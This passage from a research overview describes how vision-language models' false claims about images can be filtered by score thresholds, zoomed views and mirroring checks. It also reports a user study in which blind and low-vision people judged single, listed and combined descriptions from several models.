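| Limit on false claims | Asserted | True claims asserted | False claims asserted | True claims withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | 40 | 32 | 8 | 18 |
| 5% | 18 | 17 | 1 | 33 |

Tightening the limit from 20% to 5% removes 7 more false claims and 15 more true ones. At 5%, the program withholds two-thirds of the model's true claims. It withholds this many because the scores of true and false claims overlap, and because half the claims were false to begin with.

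Xu and colleagues reduced the overlap by having the program zoom in on five parts of the picture for borderline claims and keep the highest score. Zooming can also raise the score of a false claim, so the program needs a new threshold, set on scores that include the zoomed views. With the old threshold, the share of false claims exceeded the limit in all 300 trials.

The next table gives the share of claims that the program could assert with a statistical guarantee, meaning at least 90% confidence that the limit holds. This requirement is stricter than the measurement above, so the shares are lower. The left half uses 3,000 claims that the researchers wrote. The right half uses objects that LLaVA mentioned when describing 1,563 pictures, and 20.6% of those objects were hallucinated.

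| Limit on false claims | Written claims, filter only | Written claims, with zoom | Model's own claims, filter only | Model's own claims, with zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 24% | 34% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% | 75% | 74% |

At the 10% limit, zooming let the program assert more of both kinds of claim. At 20%, it helped only with the written claims. At 5%, it seems to reduce how many written claims the program can assert, but the program also chose which scores count as borderline, and choosing among more options requires stronger evidence for the same guarantee. With equally strict evidence, the filter alone could assert only 4% of the written claims. For the model's own descriptions, no threshold could guarantee the 5% limit.

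The gain from zooming suggests that some errors happen because the model takes in too little of the detail in the picture. In a related test, the researchers used another model to choose where to zoom, which nearly doubled the benefit for small objects. But the images were mostly clear photographs from COCO. Enlarging a blurred label doesn't make it sharper, and cropping can't show what was outside the frame.

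Mirroring the image can also test claims about left and right. A correct claim that a cup is to the left of a plate should become less probable when the image is mirrored. For left/right claims, this check had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the black-image score. This method uses the comparison to withhold claims, whereas visual contrastive decoding uses one to choose words.

### Showing users where descriptions disagree

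Chen and colleagues changed the descriptions users hear without changing the models. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same picture and prompt three times each, producing nine descriptions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split these into individual facts and grouped the facts about the same thing. It then wrote a combined description, with alternatives such as "a side table or a nightstand", and a short summary of what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on, and what only one of them mentioned.

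Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried three formats: a single description, a list of all nine descriptions, and the combined description with its summary. Each person judged nine pictures, three per format, and had up to four minutes per picture to flag anything unreliable. A third of the pictures were poor quality. The researchers counted a flag as correct if the claim was false or impossible to verify from the picture.

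| | One description | List of nine | Combined, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct flags, all pictures | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms, all pictures | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Correct flags, poor-quality pictures | 11 | 39 | 49 |
| False alarms, poor-quality pictures | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined format as with a single description. Correct flags rose faster than false alarms, especially for the poor-quality pictures, where 38 more correct flags came with only one false alarm. Some of the increase arose because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. The study doesn't show what share of the errors people caught in each format.

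The single descriptions gave people few clues to possible errors. People mostly flagged descriptions that lacked detail or used words such as "appears to be". One participant trusted the description of a chart because it sounded factual and had no such words, although the chart was among the pictures whose descriptions had the most factual errors. With the combined format, disagreement between descriptions prompted 112 of the 118 flags.

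The lower reliability ratings were probably justified for these pictures, which the researchers chose because they were hard to describe. But the study didn't include easy pictures with accurate descriptions, so it can't show whether people learned when to trust a model or just trusted it less. People may also come to doubt correct statements. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models mentioned it, mistaking an omission for a disagreement.

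Agreement between models can also mislead, because different models may share a language prior. In the product study, a summary of the four captions for the cropped pack of Sprite Zero would have given Pepsi as the majority answer.
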